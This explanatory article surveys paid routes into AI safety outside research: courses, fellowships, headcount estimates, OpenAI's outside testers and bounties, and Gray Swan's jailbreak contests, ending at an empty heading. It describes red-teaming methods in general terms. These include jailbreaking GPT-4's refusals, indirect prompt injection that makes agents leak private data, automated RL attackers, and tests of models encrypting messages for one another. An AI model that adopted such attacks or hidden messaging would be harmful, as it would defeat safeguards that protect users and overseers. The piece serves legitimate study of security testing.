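# Paid work in AI safety outside full-time research: the routes in, and how the field has received them

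## The research ladder and the paid work outside it

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The harm may come from people who misuse a system, say to break into a computer network or design a weapon, or from a system that acts against its developers' intentions. Researchers look for training methods that give models safe aims, study what goes on inside a model as it answers, and build ways to monitor and restrain models in use. Policy specialists work on standards, laws and international agreements. A good deal of the paid work is neither research nor policy. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, a guide to the danger of AI systems seeking power, lists operations management, executive assistance, communications, journalism and grantmaking among the ways to help. The list leaves out people who are paid to attack models, or to take the same tests as the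 models so that their scores can be compared.

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay for part of this work, through their own safety teams and contracts with outside testers. Governments fund public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Independent nonprofits depend mostly on philanthropy, above all on Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

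The philanthropic money ties the field to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and pursue the most effective ways of doing good. 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known source of career advice, began warning about catastrophic AI risk in 2016, six years before the release of ChatGPT, according to *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026). In those years EA donors funded many of the first safety organisations, EA advisers sent people to work at them, and local EA groups ran reading courses on the subject. These ties still affect hiring. Organisations advertise on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, and fill many posts through referrals. They also look for "mission alignment", meaning commitment to the organisation's purpose.

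### From a reading course to a research job

An aspiring safety researcher can follow a sequence that most people in the field would recognise: an introductory course, a coding bootcamp, a part-time research project, a full-time fellowship and then a first job.

The introductory course usually comes from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that grew out of an EA group in Cambridge. Most people start with its *AGI Strategy* course. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The course is free and takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks. Each day or week, participants do three hours of reading and writing, then join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion led by a facilitator. Recent groups have included teachers, lawyers and community organisers. People with some technical knowledge can go on to *Technical AI Safety*, a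 30-hour course with the same format, which BlueDot presents as preparation for the later steps of the ladder. BlueDot reports more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. It does not define the term beside that figure, which also does not show how many graduates would have found such work without the course.

The bootcamp is ARENA (2026), the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.) ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering in person in London over four or five weeks, the first of which is an optional review of neural networks. Its ninth round ran from 5 October to 6 November 2026. Some alumni have gone straight into engineering jobs at the UK AI Security Institute or at nonprofits that test models, but many go on to another programme first. In its report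 on the eighth round, which ended in June 2026, ARENA (2026) counted eight participants applying for alignment roles and five planning to apply later.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, gives many people their first experience of research. It is remote and part-time. A mentor proposes a project, and participants work on it for about three months alongside a degree or a job.

MATS is the best known of the research fellowships, which pair newcomers with established researchers for a few months and often serve as a trial for hiring. For its autumn 2026 round, MATS (2026) offered ten weeks in Berkeley or London with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several nonprofits. Fellows received $5,000 a month, a further $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. MATS is usually the first step that pays everyone who gets in, as BlueDot's courses are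 free but unpaid and ARENA covers expenses. BlueDot also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people leaving a job to enter the field, but applicants have to win those separately.

The next step after the fellowship is a junior research post at a company, institute or nonprofit. These places are scarcer because a senior researcher can supervise only a few beginners, and the field has few senior researchers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 open roles of all kinds from the hiring systems of eight organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four roles, were open to people early in their careers, counting any title with a word such as "intern" or "fellow" and any advertisement asking for two years' experience or less. Explicitly senior titles made up 46%. Eleven advertisements gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median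 was four. The sample of organisations is small and the count misses posts that employers fill without advertising, so it is decent evidence that entry-level openings are scarce but weak evidence of exactly how scarce.

Nobody has to take these steps in order. BlueDot recommends its strategy course before the technical one but does not require it, and MATS accepts technical researchers with no experience of machine learning. People may well take whichever step is open at the time. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of funded ways into the field, programmes run once or twice a year with short application windows, and applications for many of the coming winter's programmes had already closed by October.

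### Counting the field

No one keeps a register of people who work on AI safety. The most detailed public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted on the EA Forum in September 2025. Its author used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites, and estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each (two people working half-time make one). Where only part of an organisation works on AI safety, the author guessed the fraction. The count came to about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, 1,100 in all. For 2022, the author estimated 400, of whom 300 were technical.

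The underlying lists are rough. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears twice among the technical organisations, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, but a reader who had worked there commented that perhaps a quarter of its work related to the risks in question. Another reader thought undercounting was the larger error, because many people in universities and elsewhere do safety work without using the label. The author agreed that the total measures employment at AI safety organisations and is a proxy for the size of the field.

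The entries for companies are probably the weakest. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 technical and 10 governance staff at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the safety staff of the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted roughly 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat puts OpenAI's share at about 200, eight times the figure in the 2025 count. Both figures could be right, because some people include content moderation and product policy in "safety roles" and others count only alignment research.

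The 2025 count also has a flaw as a measure of work outside research, because "non-technical" does not mean "non-research". Of the 489 people on the non-technical list, 161 work at organisations that the author classes as research bodies, and many of the rest study policy. The technical list also includes 20 people at MATS and 18 at Constellation, a Berkeley organisation that runs programmes and shared offices for the field. Much of the work at both organisations is support for researchers.

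In spring 2026, Constellation and Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university AI safety groups, estimated that the field had a few hundred people in non-research roles and a few thousand researchers. They described no method, and they had a reason to stress the imbalance because they were announcing a training programme for non-researchers. Their figure for researchers alone also exceeds the entire 2025 count. They may have defined "researcher" more broadly, or included some of the 2,000 to 2,500 people they expected to pass through research fellowships in 2026. Still, their total is consistent with the view of 80,000 Hours, which regards 1,100 as a likely undercount and estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks.

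The best estimate for 2026 is that a few thousand people work in AI safety, several hundred of whom do something other than research. The ratio could be five to one or fifteen to one, and nobody has published a count that would settle it.

### The work and how it pays

Red-teamers attack a system, on its owner's behalf or with permission, to find failures before others do. With a language model, they often use a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what its safeguards should block. Evaluators run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The two jobs overlap, but evaluators generally fix the tasks and scoring in advance so that they can compare models, while red-teamers can try anything that might work.

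Many evaluations need a human baseline, which measures how long skilled people take on the same task and how often they succeed. If a model fixes a software bug, the result is hard to interpret without knowing whether a good engineer needs ten minutes or two days. Evaluators therefore pay people to do the tasks while being timed.

People in the field loosely use "generalist" to mean staff outside research and policy analysis, such as programme managers, operations staff, recruiters and chiefs of staff. Several organisations say they cannot find enough of them. The word can mislead, because some of these jobs require considerable knowledge of AI safety and its organisations, and others require professional training in finance or law.

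The same task can be done on quite different terms, so sorting the routes by task alone is of limited use. A person can break models for a prize, an hourly fee or a salary. The form of payment is a better guide to what kind of living the work offers and who bears the risk when it goes badly.

A prize or bounty pays for a specified result, such as a successful attack, a reported flaw or a test task that the buyer accepts. Entry is often easy, and a newcomer with no credentials can win. But someone who spends a month and finds nothing may earn nothing. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in breaking AI models, pays this way. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, have sometimes done so too.

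An hourly contract pays red-teamers for their time, whether or not their attacks succeed. They may still run short of hours, because the client can stop buying them when testing ends. Trajectory Labs, which supplies red-teamers, hires on these terms, as do the firms that sell human-written data and ratings to AI companies.

Fixed-term programmes pay a secure stipend, but only for a few months, and provide mentors and introductions to employers. Until recently, nearly all of them trained researchers. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or do "field-building", which means recruiting, training and connecting people in the field.

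Most people want a salaried job. Research managers, operations staff, permanent red-teamers at AI companies and testers at the UK AI Security Institute all have one. These jobs are the hardest to get without a track record, which is a large part of why people accept less secure work.

These workers hope to gain what is usually called career capital, the skills, references, contacts and credentials that make later jobs easier to get. That is a reasonable goal, but it is also convenient for employers, who can offer career capital in place of money. Workers don't know what it is worth until they apply for their next job.

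### Where the work is advertised

Applicants find much of this work through two websites with roots in effective altruism. The first is the 80,000 Hours job board. *AI safety needs more than engineers*, published by 80,000 Hours, is by a writer and researcher who went to graduate school for medieval history because they assumed the field needed only technical talent and money. It advises readers without technical skills to learn what the risks are and to make their abilities visible through a website, testimonials or published writing, and then directs them to the job board.

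Staff choose which jobs go on that board, and their choices have drawn criticism. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an EA Forum essay, objected that 80,000 Hours listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety when some of them looked like lobbying or engineering support, and that it didn't warn applicants about the companies' conduct. The strength of this objection depends partly on whether safety-minded people do any good inside such companies. Either way, applicants cannot tell from the category alone whether a job consists of safety work.

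The second site, the EA Opportunities Board, lists jobs alongside courses, training programmes and part-time work, so contract red-teaming can appear on the same board as ARENA. In one listing, *AI Red Teamer*, Trajectory Labs sought a contractor to find weaknesses in leading models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, for an unnamed AI security startup. The work was remote, with flexible hours. Trajectory Labs wanted someone with a record of successful jailbreaks who could write some Python scripts and work independently. The listing did not mention a degree. Applicants would fill in a short form, complete a practical challenge and have a 30-minute interview.

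The job board's labels are more favorable than the description justifies. The board lists the role as part-time, though the minimum is 30 hours a week. It also tags the job with three "routes to impact": direct high impact on an important cause, building career capital, and testing one's fit for a career path. Nothing in the description supports the first. The second is plausible, since a contractor would get daily practice on the strongest models of the time and direct access to experienced founders. But the client was a "stealth" startup, one that keeps its business private, and a contractor who cannot describe the work may have little to show the next employer beyond a reference. The listing gives no rate of pay, and according to a note at the bottom, an AI wrote the description.

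## OpenAI's outside testers, from invited experts to bounties

Trajectory Labs' client was anonymous, but OpenAI has published a lot about how it uses outside testers. It began in early 2022, when it asked experts to test DALL·E 2, an image generator. Since then it has tried a standing pool of experts, several bounties, and contracts with specialist firms. It also employs its own red-teamers.

### Testing GPT-4

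The priorities of OpenAI's outside testing depend on the product, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). For GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the risk of a model acting autonomously or seeking power. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it was more concerned about misinformation and bias. OpenAI turned some of the GPT-4 testers' findings into permanent tests. For instance, after testers noticed that the model could encrypt and decrypt text, OpenAI followed up with evaluations of whether one model could encrypt a message for another to read.

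The fullest account of what the work was like is Nathan Labenz's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* Labenz is an entrepreneur whose company, Waymark, makes video advertisements with AI. He published the account in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. The 80,000 Hours podcast included a longer spoken version. Both versions rely on Labenz's recollections and give OpenAI's side only as he reports it.

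Labenz became a tester without applying. Waymark was a small customer with a record of useful feedback, so OpenAI gave it an early look at the model in August 2022. He thought the staff who interviewed him about the model underrated it. When he asked whether there was a safety review he could join, they invited him to the testers' Slack channel. Many of the roughly 30 people in the group were accomplished in their own fields, but by his estimate only half took an active part, and most had little skill at getting good work out of a language model. OpenAI gave them little direction or feedback and told them not to run benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models.

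He dropped his other work and tested GPT-4 for 80 hours a week over two months. He had heard that other testers got $100 an hour, perhaps up to a cap, but nobody at OpenAI raised the subject with him, he never asked, and he worked unpaid. Few people without a company of their own could have afforded to do that. At the rumoured rate, his nearly 700 hours would have earned him close to $70,000 if there was no cap.

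The first version Labenz tested would help with practically anything, including violence. OpenAI later supplied a version that it expected to refuse such requests. Labenz got past the refusals within minutes, and when he reported this, a staff member replied that they could not reproduce it. He thought GPT-4 was too weak to cause a catastrophe and supported its release. He worried about the next model, because capabilities seemed to be growing faster than OpenAI's control over them. He asked whether the company had set conditions for release and what it would do if a stronger model remained uncontrolled. The staff running the project told him they could not discuss it.

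Labenz then told them he felt he had to raise the matter with someone more senior. He consulted a few friends in AI safety, who advised him to speak to OpenAI's board and put him in touch with a member. The board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Soon afterwards another tester told OpenAI that Labenz had been talking to people outside the company, and the project's staff removed Labenz on a video call. The board member wrote that they had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and would handle the question internally.

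His opinion of OpenAI improved over the following year. The company launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and much better safeguards than those he had tested. He wrote to recommend that OpenAI tell future testers more about its plans, and the staff answered that they had learned from the first attempt and would do some things differently. He still had a complaint about one of the failures he had formally reported, in which the model complied with a request it plainly should have refused. He tried the request again on each new version of GPT-4 and wrote to OpenAI each time it worked. The company thanked him, but the model did not refuse until the GPT-4 Turbo version of November 2023, and a subtler wording still worked.

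On LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, commenters read the story mainly for clues about the board's quarrel with Altman. They argued over which board member Labenz had met and how a board member could have failed to try the model. Prospective testers can learn more from how little standing Labenz had. He mentions no contract, and he had no way to learn what became of his findings and no protection when he took a concern to the board. He kept quiet for a year, partly because he feared damaging Waymark's relationship with OpenAI. He has since argued that governments should stop companies from cutting testers off for reporting concerns.

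### The Red Teaming Network

In September 2023 OpenAI set out to replace one-off invitations with a pool of experts it could call on at any stage of a model's development. The call for applicants, *OpenAI Red Teaming Network*, listed 26 fields, including cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and alignment, but also anthropology, education, law, finance, child safety and linguistics. OpenAI wanted expertise in a relevant field, an interest in AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It did not require experience with AI or technical ability, and it favoured people from varied backgrounds and countries who spoke more than one language.

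OpenAI would pay members for their time on projects, at a rate it did not publish. The commitment could be as small as five hours a year. OpenAI would decide whom to contact for each project and warned members not to expect to test every model. It also planned to "emphasize new perspectives" in later projects, which might have lowered a member's chance of being called again, even after good work. Members could keep publishing their own research, but a non-disclosure agreement covered the testing, and OpenAI warned that involvement in projects could remain confidential indefinitely.

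Testers could not live on this work. Even at the $100 an hour that Labenz had heard about, five to ten hours a year would bring in $500 to $1,000, and OpenAI guaranteed no hours. The terms suit a chemist or lawyer who already has a salary and would like to see an unreleased model. They are poor for someone trying to change careers, because confidentiality limits what a tester can show an employer, although OpenAI does publish some findings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

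Early access may have been worth more to testers than the fee. Ahmad and colleagues list "picking early winners" among the drawbacks of external testing, because testers with research or business interests get a head start on everyone else. They regard this as a fairness problem that companies should address. The head start mostly benefits testers who already have a laboratory or a company in which to use it.

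Applications to the network closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI wrote at the time that it might open another round "in the near future", but in November 2026 its page for the network still listed applications as closed. Existing members may still get work, but newcomers can't count on being able to join.

### From human findings to automated tests

In November 2024 OpenAI published two papers on red-teaming, one about outside experts and one about automation. The first, by Ahmad and colleagues, describes how the company plans a round of testing. Its staff pick the risks to examine, recruit suitable people, and then choose which version of the model to share. Testers can see what the model is capable of if they get a version without safeguards, but their findings may be out of date by the time of release. A nearly finished version is closer to what users will encounter, though it leaves less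 time to fix problems. Testers get instructions, which may be open-ended or tied to a particular threat, and usually record each finding in a set format with a severity rating.

The set format matters because OpenAI reuses the results. When outside testers found gaps in DALL·E 3's safeguards, the company took their prompts as a starting point, had GPT-4 write many more, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or suitably rewrote the bad ones. OpenAI can repeat a test like that on later models without paying the testers again, so good testers gradually remove the need for some of their own work. Ahmad and colleagues recommend reusing results this way partly because human red-teaming takes a great deal of money and staff time.

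The second paper is *Diverse And Effective Red Teaming With Auto-Generated Rewards And Multi-Step Reinforcement Learning*. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), an automated attacker can produce far more attempts than a person, but earlier systems tended either to repeat a few attacks that worked or to invent new ones that didn't. To address this, OpenAI's researchers first have a capable model brainstorm goals, meaning kinds of bad behaviour that an attacker might want from the target. They then train a separate model to pursue those goals by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each attempt and adjusts towards whatever scores well. One part of the reward is for achieving the specific goal and another is for differing from past attempts, so the model earns little by repeating an attack or by trying a new one that fails.

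OpenAI presented human and automated testing as complementary. People are good at noticing kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for. For example, testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering. An automated attacker needs a goal and a way to score success, and OpenAI might not have thought to supply either for this failure before the testers found it.

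### Bounties

OpenAI's oldest bounty predates the network. In April 2023 it began paying for ordinary security flaws in its products through Bugcrowd, a website that runs such programmes for companies. Fortune (2023) reported that 14 flaws had been found by the day after the announcement, with an average payout of $1,287.50. The EA Opportunities Board lists the scheme under AI safety as *Bug Bounty Program*, with rewards of $200 to $20,000, and tags it as a way to test one's fit for a career and to engage more with effective altruism. The career tag is fair for someone considering information security, but the effective altruism tag is hard to explain, since a person can report a flaw without meeting anyone in the movement.

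By March 2026 OpenAI had paid rewards for 409 security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. DIGIT put the average payout over the latest three months at $590.95. At that average, a bounty hunter would need eight or nine rewarded reports a month to match the $5,000 that MATS pays its fellows. Since the programme began, OpenAI had rewarded only eleven or twelve reports a month from all participants combined.

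The second kind of bounty is for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first "universal" jailbreak, a single prompt that got ChatGPT's agent to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions in a set. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions for its user, such as browsing websites.) The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would win $10,000. OpenAI invited testers it already trusted and accepted applications from people with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants sent a brief track record and a 150-word plan, and those admitted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, answers and findings.

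OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) repeated the same prizes a few weeks later. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the questions to five. On 9 July 2026, the company made the scheme a continuing private programme with rolling applications and doubled the top prize to $50,000 (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes, so applicants have little basis for judging their odds.

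The third, which OpenAI announced in March 2026 in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, is open to the public. It covers harm outside the usual definition of a security flaw, such as when a third party plants text that takes control of a user's agent and makes it leak private information. Such an attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI directs people who specialise in them to its private programmes. The top reward is $7,500, for a serious and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear steps for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

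Actual payments have been far smaller. In the first few days DIGIT counted two rewards averaging $500. Weeks or months later, an EA Forum essay, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, counted six rewards and a recent average of $250, the minimum. The essay dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so the six rewards came over a shorter period than the essay implies. It considers three explanations for the low number: OpenAI's products may already be robust, too few people may know about the scheme, or the company may be defining valid reports narrowly to save money. It favours the first but notes that outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts and why.

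The essay also objects to the 50% rule because an attack that works once can still do serious damage. That is true, but some threshold is probably necessary to keep staff from investigating flukes, and OpenAI does accept less reliable attacks when the impact is high. The essay's complaint about entry to the private programmes is stronger. The $25,000 and $50,000 prizes go to people who can already show relevant experience, so beginners are left with the public scheme and its $250 rewards. The essay proposes a practice environment where applicants without a record could show their ability. Gray Swan's open contests are closer to that than anything OpenAI runs.

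### What automation leaves for people

AI systems can now do much of the technical work that the security bounty rewards. *GPT‑6 Cyber* (OpenAI, November 2026) introduced a model trained to find exploitable flaws and confirm that they are real, within limits that a human researcher sets. The same month, OpenAI announced a round of testing in which researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's own defences. In this arrangement, people still direct the search and judge the results, but one person can examine much more than before.

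Yet OpenAI's prices for human findings have gone up. Besides doubling the biology prize, it raised the maximum security bounty in November 2026 to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. This is probably because the remaining flaws are harder to find and more harmful if missed. Even with higher prices per finding, fewer people could be earning anything, and bounty hunters can use AI too, which makes it harder for a beginner to find something first. OpenAI does not publish how many hours of human testing it buys, so the overall effect on demand is uncertain.

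Ahmad and colleagues expected testers to need more knowledge over time. As models improve, it takes more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous and more effort to get past the safeguards. A layperson could see that the first version of GPT-4 would help with violence, but it takes a biologist to tell whether a plausible laboratory protocol would work. This favours people with deep knowledge of a risky subject and makes a general talent for tricking chatbots less valuable than it was in 2022. Automation can also spare testers some of the disturbing material they would otherwise have to read.

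More of the work also goes to organisations. In its case study *OpenAI*, the security company ControlPlane describes red-teaming GPT-4o, o3-mini and two of OpenAI's agents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The rules for these assessments cover settling disputes, talking with employees and publishing results. Labenz had no such terms in 2022. However, the terms apply to organisations, so an individual would have to get a job at one to work under them.

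## Gray Swan Arena: prize contests that lead to jobs

Beginners who can't get into OpenAI's private programmes can go to the Gray Swan Arena, a website where anyone can try to break AI models for prizes. The company behind it, Gray Swan, also sells automated attack tools and software that monitors models in use. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University founded the company, and it has raised $40 million from investors. Dziemian's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* advertised the Arena's first contest with $40,000 in prizes and "priority consideration" for jobs and internships at Gray Swan.

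### How a contest works

The best-documented contest ran in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes it. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each of which gave an AI agent a job and some simulated tools, gave the entrant a goal, and stated what would count as success. In one, the entrant had to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Other goals were sillier. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, an article for Gray Swan, Croft interviewed a contestant whose favourite task was to get a financial assistant to explain why cereal is a soup. This counted as a failure by the assistant, which was supposed to stay on topic.

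Entrants don't know which model they are attacking, and anyone who tries to find out risks disqualification. In a later contest, the website gave each entrant a different set of false names for the models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) explains that this was meant to stop entrants from concentrating on the models they expected to be weak. Anonymity probably also makes it easier for developers to enter models they have not yet released, as several did in spring 2025.

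An AI system judges each submission quickly. In the spring 2025 contest, entrants who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to human experts at the UK AI Security Institute, which coordinated the judging with its American counterpart. People who submit reports for OpenAI's bounties have less protection because the company judges the reports itself.

Gray Swan split the spring 2025 prize money across several leaderboards. Some rewarded the number of successful attacks, others rewarded speed, and there were also prizes for being the first to break something. Speed prizes favour people who can make time when a new batch of tasks appears.

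Between the big contests, entrants can practise in the Proving Ground, a free series of weekly challenges that began on 25 June 2025. Gray Swan releases four new target behaviours every Wednesday and awards ten points for each success. The points count towards a global ranking, and each entrant has a public profile that lists the kinds of attack they have practised. The Proving Ground has no cash prizes of its own. Entrants may use AI to help write an attack, but they must submit every message by hand.

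Gray Swan may invite top performers from its public contests to work on paid, private tests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company runs closed arenas for AI companies, sometimes with models that have no safeguards. Gray Swan vets the participants, who sign non-disclosure agreements.

### From chatbots to agents

The first contest opened on 7 September 2024 and ran into October. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts on 25 models. The targets were chatbots, and most were easy to jailbreak. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that entrants often jailbroke open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though a clever attacker could usually succeed within about a day.

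The agent contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it, and prizes totalled $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, an average of about 900 per person. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Entrants got every model to produce every target behaviour at least once. According to Croft, success rates ranged from 1.47% for the most robust model to 6.49% for the least robust.

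Gray Swan has since focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. In one contest, apparently held in late 2025, 464 participants carried out 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran the contest again in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August.

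On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan announced its largest contest so far, a three-week event with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The targets were agents as companies sell them, including the software that connects the model to its tools. Gray Swan ran them in simulated environments, where a successful attack could do no real damage.

Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up a test and an attack takes much more technical skill. The drop from almost 2,000 entrants to 464 fits his account, but is weak evidence because the later contest was about half as long. He also said that an undergraduate from a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience. He may be right, but he has a reason to encourage beginners. He said Gray Swan has had to work hard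 to stop its community from shrinking.

### What sponsors and governments get

The Arena gives AI companies evidence about their models before release. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, for example, describes how the model did there. Croft says in *AI Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use the attacks to strengthen later models.

The researchers behind the spring 2025 contest made a benchmark from 4,700 strong attacks selected from its results. They tried the attacks on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Most agents broke their rules on nearly every target behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. The researchers planned to add attacks from later contests and keep them all private, because a developer who had seen them could train a model to pass the test.

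Governments also need new attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the 464-person contest and receives data from it, including the attackers' strategies. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that a fixed set of known attacks stops being informative as models learn to resist them, whereas people in a contest keep looking for new ones. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own tests. The contest also gave it a way to choose which attacks to keep, since those that worked on the most robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not vice versa.

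Gray Swan also reuses the contest results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results for 78 model releases, using attacks from 19 public competitions. In *Test Safety at Scale*, Gray Swan offers the Arena to AI developers as a source of findings to cite in safety reports and submissions to regulators.

The contests cost sponsors little. The spring 2025 prizes worked out at less than ten cents for each of about 1.8 million attempts, or $2.77 for each successful attack. The smallest reward in OpenAI's public safety bounty is $250, but the two programs' payments aren't directly comparable, because a report to OpenAI has to concern a flaw in a real product and many contest entrants reused one idea against several models.

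### What entrants earn

The average entrant won about $63 in the 2024 contest and $86 in spring 2025. The 2024 figure is right only if Gray Swan paid out the full $40,000, and in June 2025 the Arena's home page still showed $38,000 of $42,000 awarded in the continuing version of that contest.

The same page listed the top 15 winners across all contests, who together had won $108,687, or 31% of the roughly $350,000 that Gray Swan had awarded by then. The leader had won $10,870 in about nine months, slightly less than a MATS fellow receives in ten weeks, and the person in fifteenth place had won $4,546. Gray Swan's totals don't show how the other entrants divided the rest, but with so much going to the top 15, the typical entrant must have won well under the average and may have won nothing.

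A contest at Anthropic shows the pattern more clearly, because the company reported every winner. Anthropic had built Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. It first offered independent jailbreakers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would work on ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found one.

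In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions. Two days in, it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four succeeded, one of them a two-person team, and Anthropic decided to pay all four, for a total of $55,000. That averages $162 per participant, or about $15 an hour, but 335 of the 339 won no money.

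HackAPrompt, another series of open contests, offers even less prize money per competitor. HackAPrompt's *Hack AI. Win Money* advertises more than 30,000 competitors and over $100,000 in prizes, or about $3 each. Learn Prompting, a company that teaches people to use and attack AI models, runs the series, and OpenAI sponsored the second edition. Like the Arena, the contest requires no background and provides free training material, so it can still be a sensible way to find out whether one likes the work.

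### How many entrants get hired

The prizes are poor pay for most people, so the case for entering depends largely on the jobs. Croft wrote in *AI Red Teaming*, shortly before the Proving Ground opened in June 2025, that four of Gray Swan's full-time staff, nine contractors and one intern, fourteen people in all, had started as contestants. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, apparently written a little later, Croft said that "more than fourteen" winners had been hired or contracted and that the Arena's Discord chat server had nearly 7,000 members.

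About one member in 500 had therefore found work at Gray Swan, and one in 1,750 had found a full-time job there. But many members of a chat group never compete, and Croft even invites people to join just to watch. The spring 2025 contest provides a better denominator. At least 2,000 or so people had competed by June, so at most 0.7% of competitors, or one in 140, had found work at Gray Swan, and about 0.2% had found full-time jobs.

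The odds of being hired are much better near the top of the ranking. Croft describes the people hired as winners, and if all fourteen came from the top hundred contestants, about one in seven of that group found work. Nine of the fourteen were contractors, and Croft does not say how many hours they got or for how long.

In *Proving Ground*, the June 2025 announcement of the weekly challenges, McDermott made a larger claim, that Gray Swan had connected "dozens of participants to contracts and jobs". This could be consistent with Croft's fourteen if it includes other employers and short private engagements, but McDermott gives no names or breakdown. If "dozens" meant 36 people, that would be only about 0.5% of the membership at the time.

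Competition for these openings has probably grown. By October 2026 the Discord server had about 15,000 members, and Gray Swan claims on its sales page to have a network of more than 23,000. To match its 2025 ratio of hires to members with 15,000 members, the company would have had to hire about 30 contestants in total. But many of those members may not be able to do the current tasks, and someone who can reliably break a modern agent has fewer rivals than the membership figure suggests. Since the October relaunch, Gray Swan has also offered certificates that skilled contestants can show to other employers.

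HackAPrompt makes similar promises with less evidence. Its organiser, Schulhoff, says in the newsletter *Win $500K in Prizes in an AI Safety Competition* that many winners of the first edition went on to well-paid jobs at AI security companies. He gives no count, and the newsletter also advertises his six-week course on becoming a red-teamer.

### Contestants who found work

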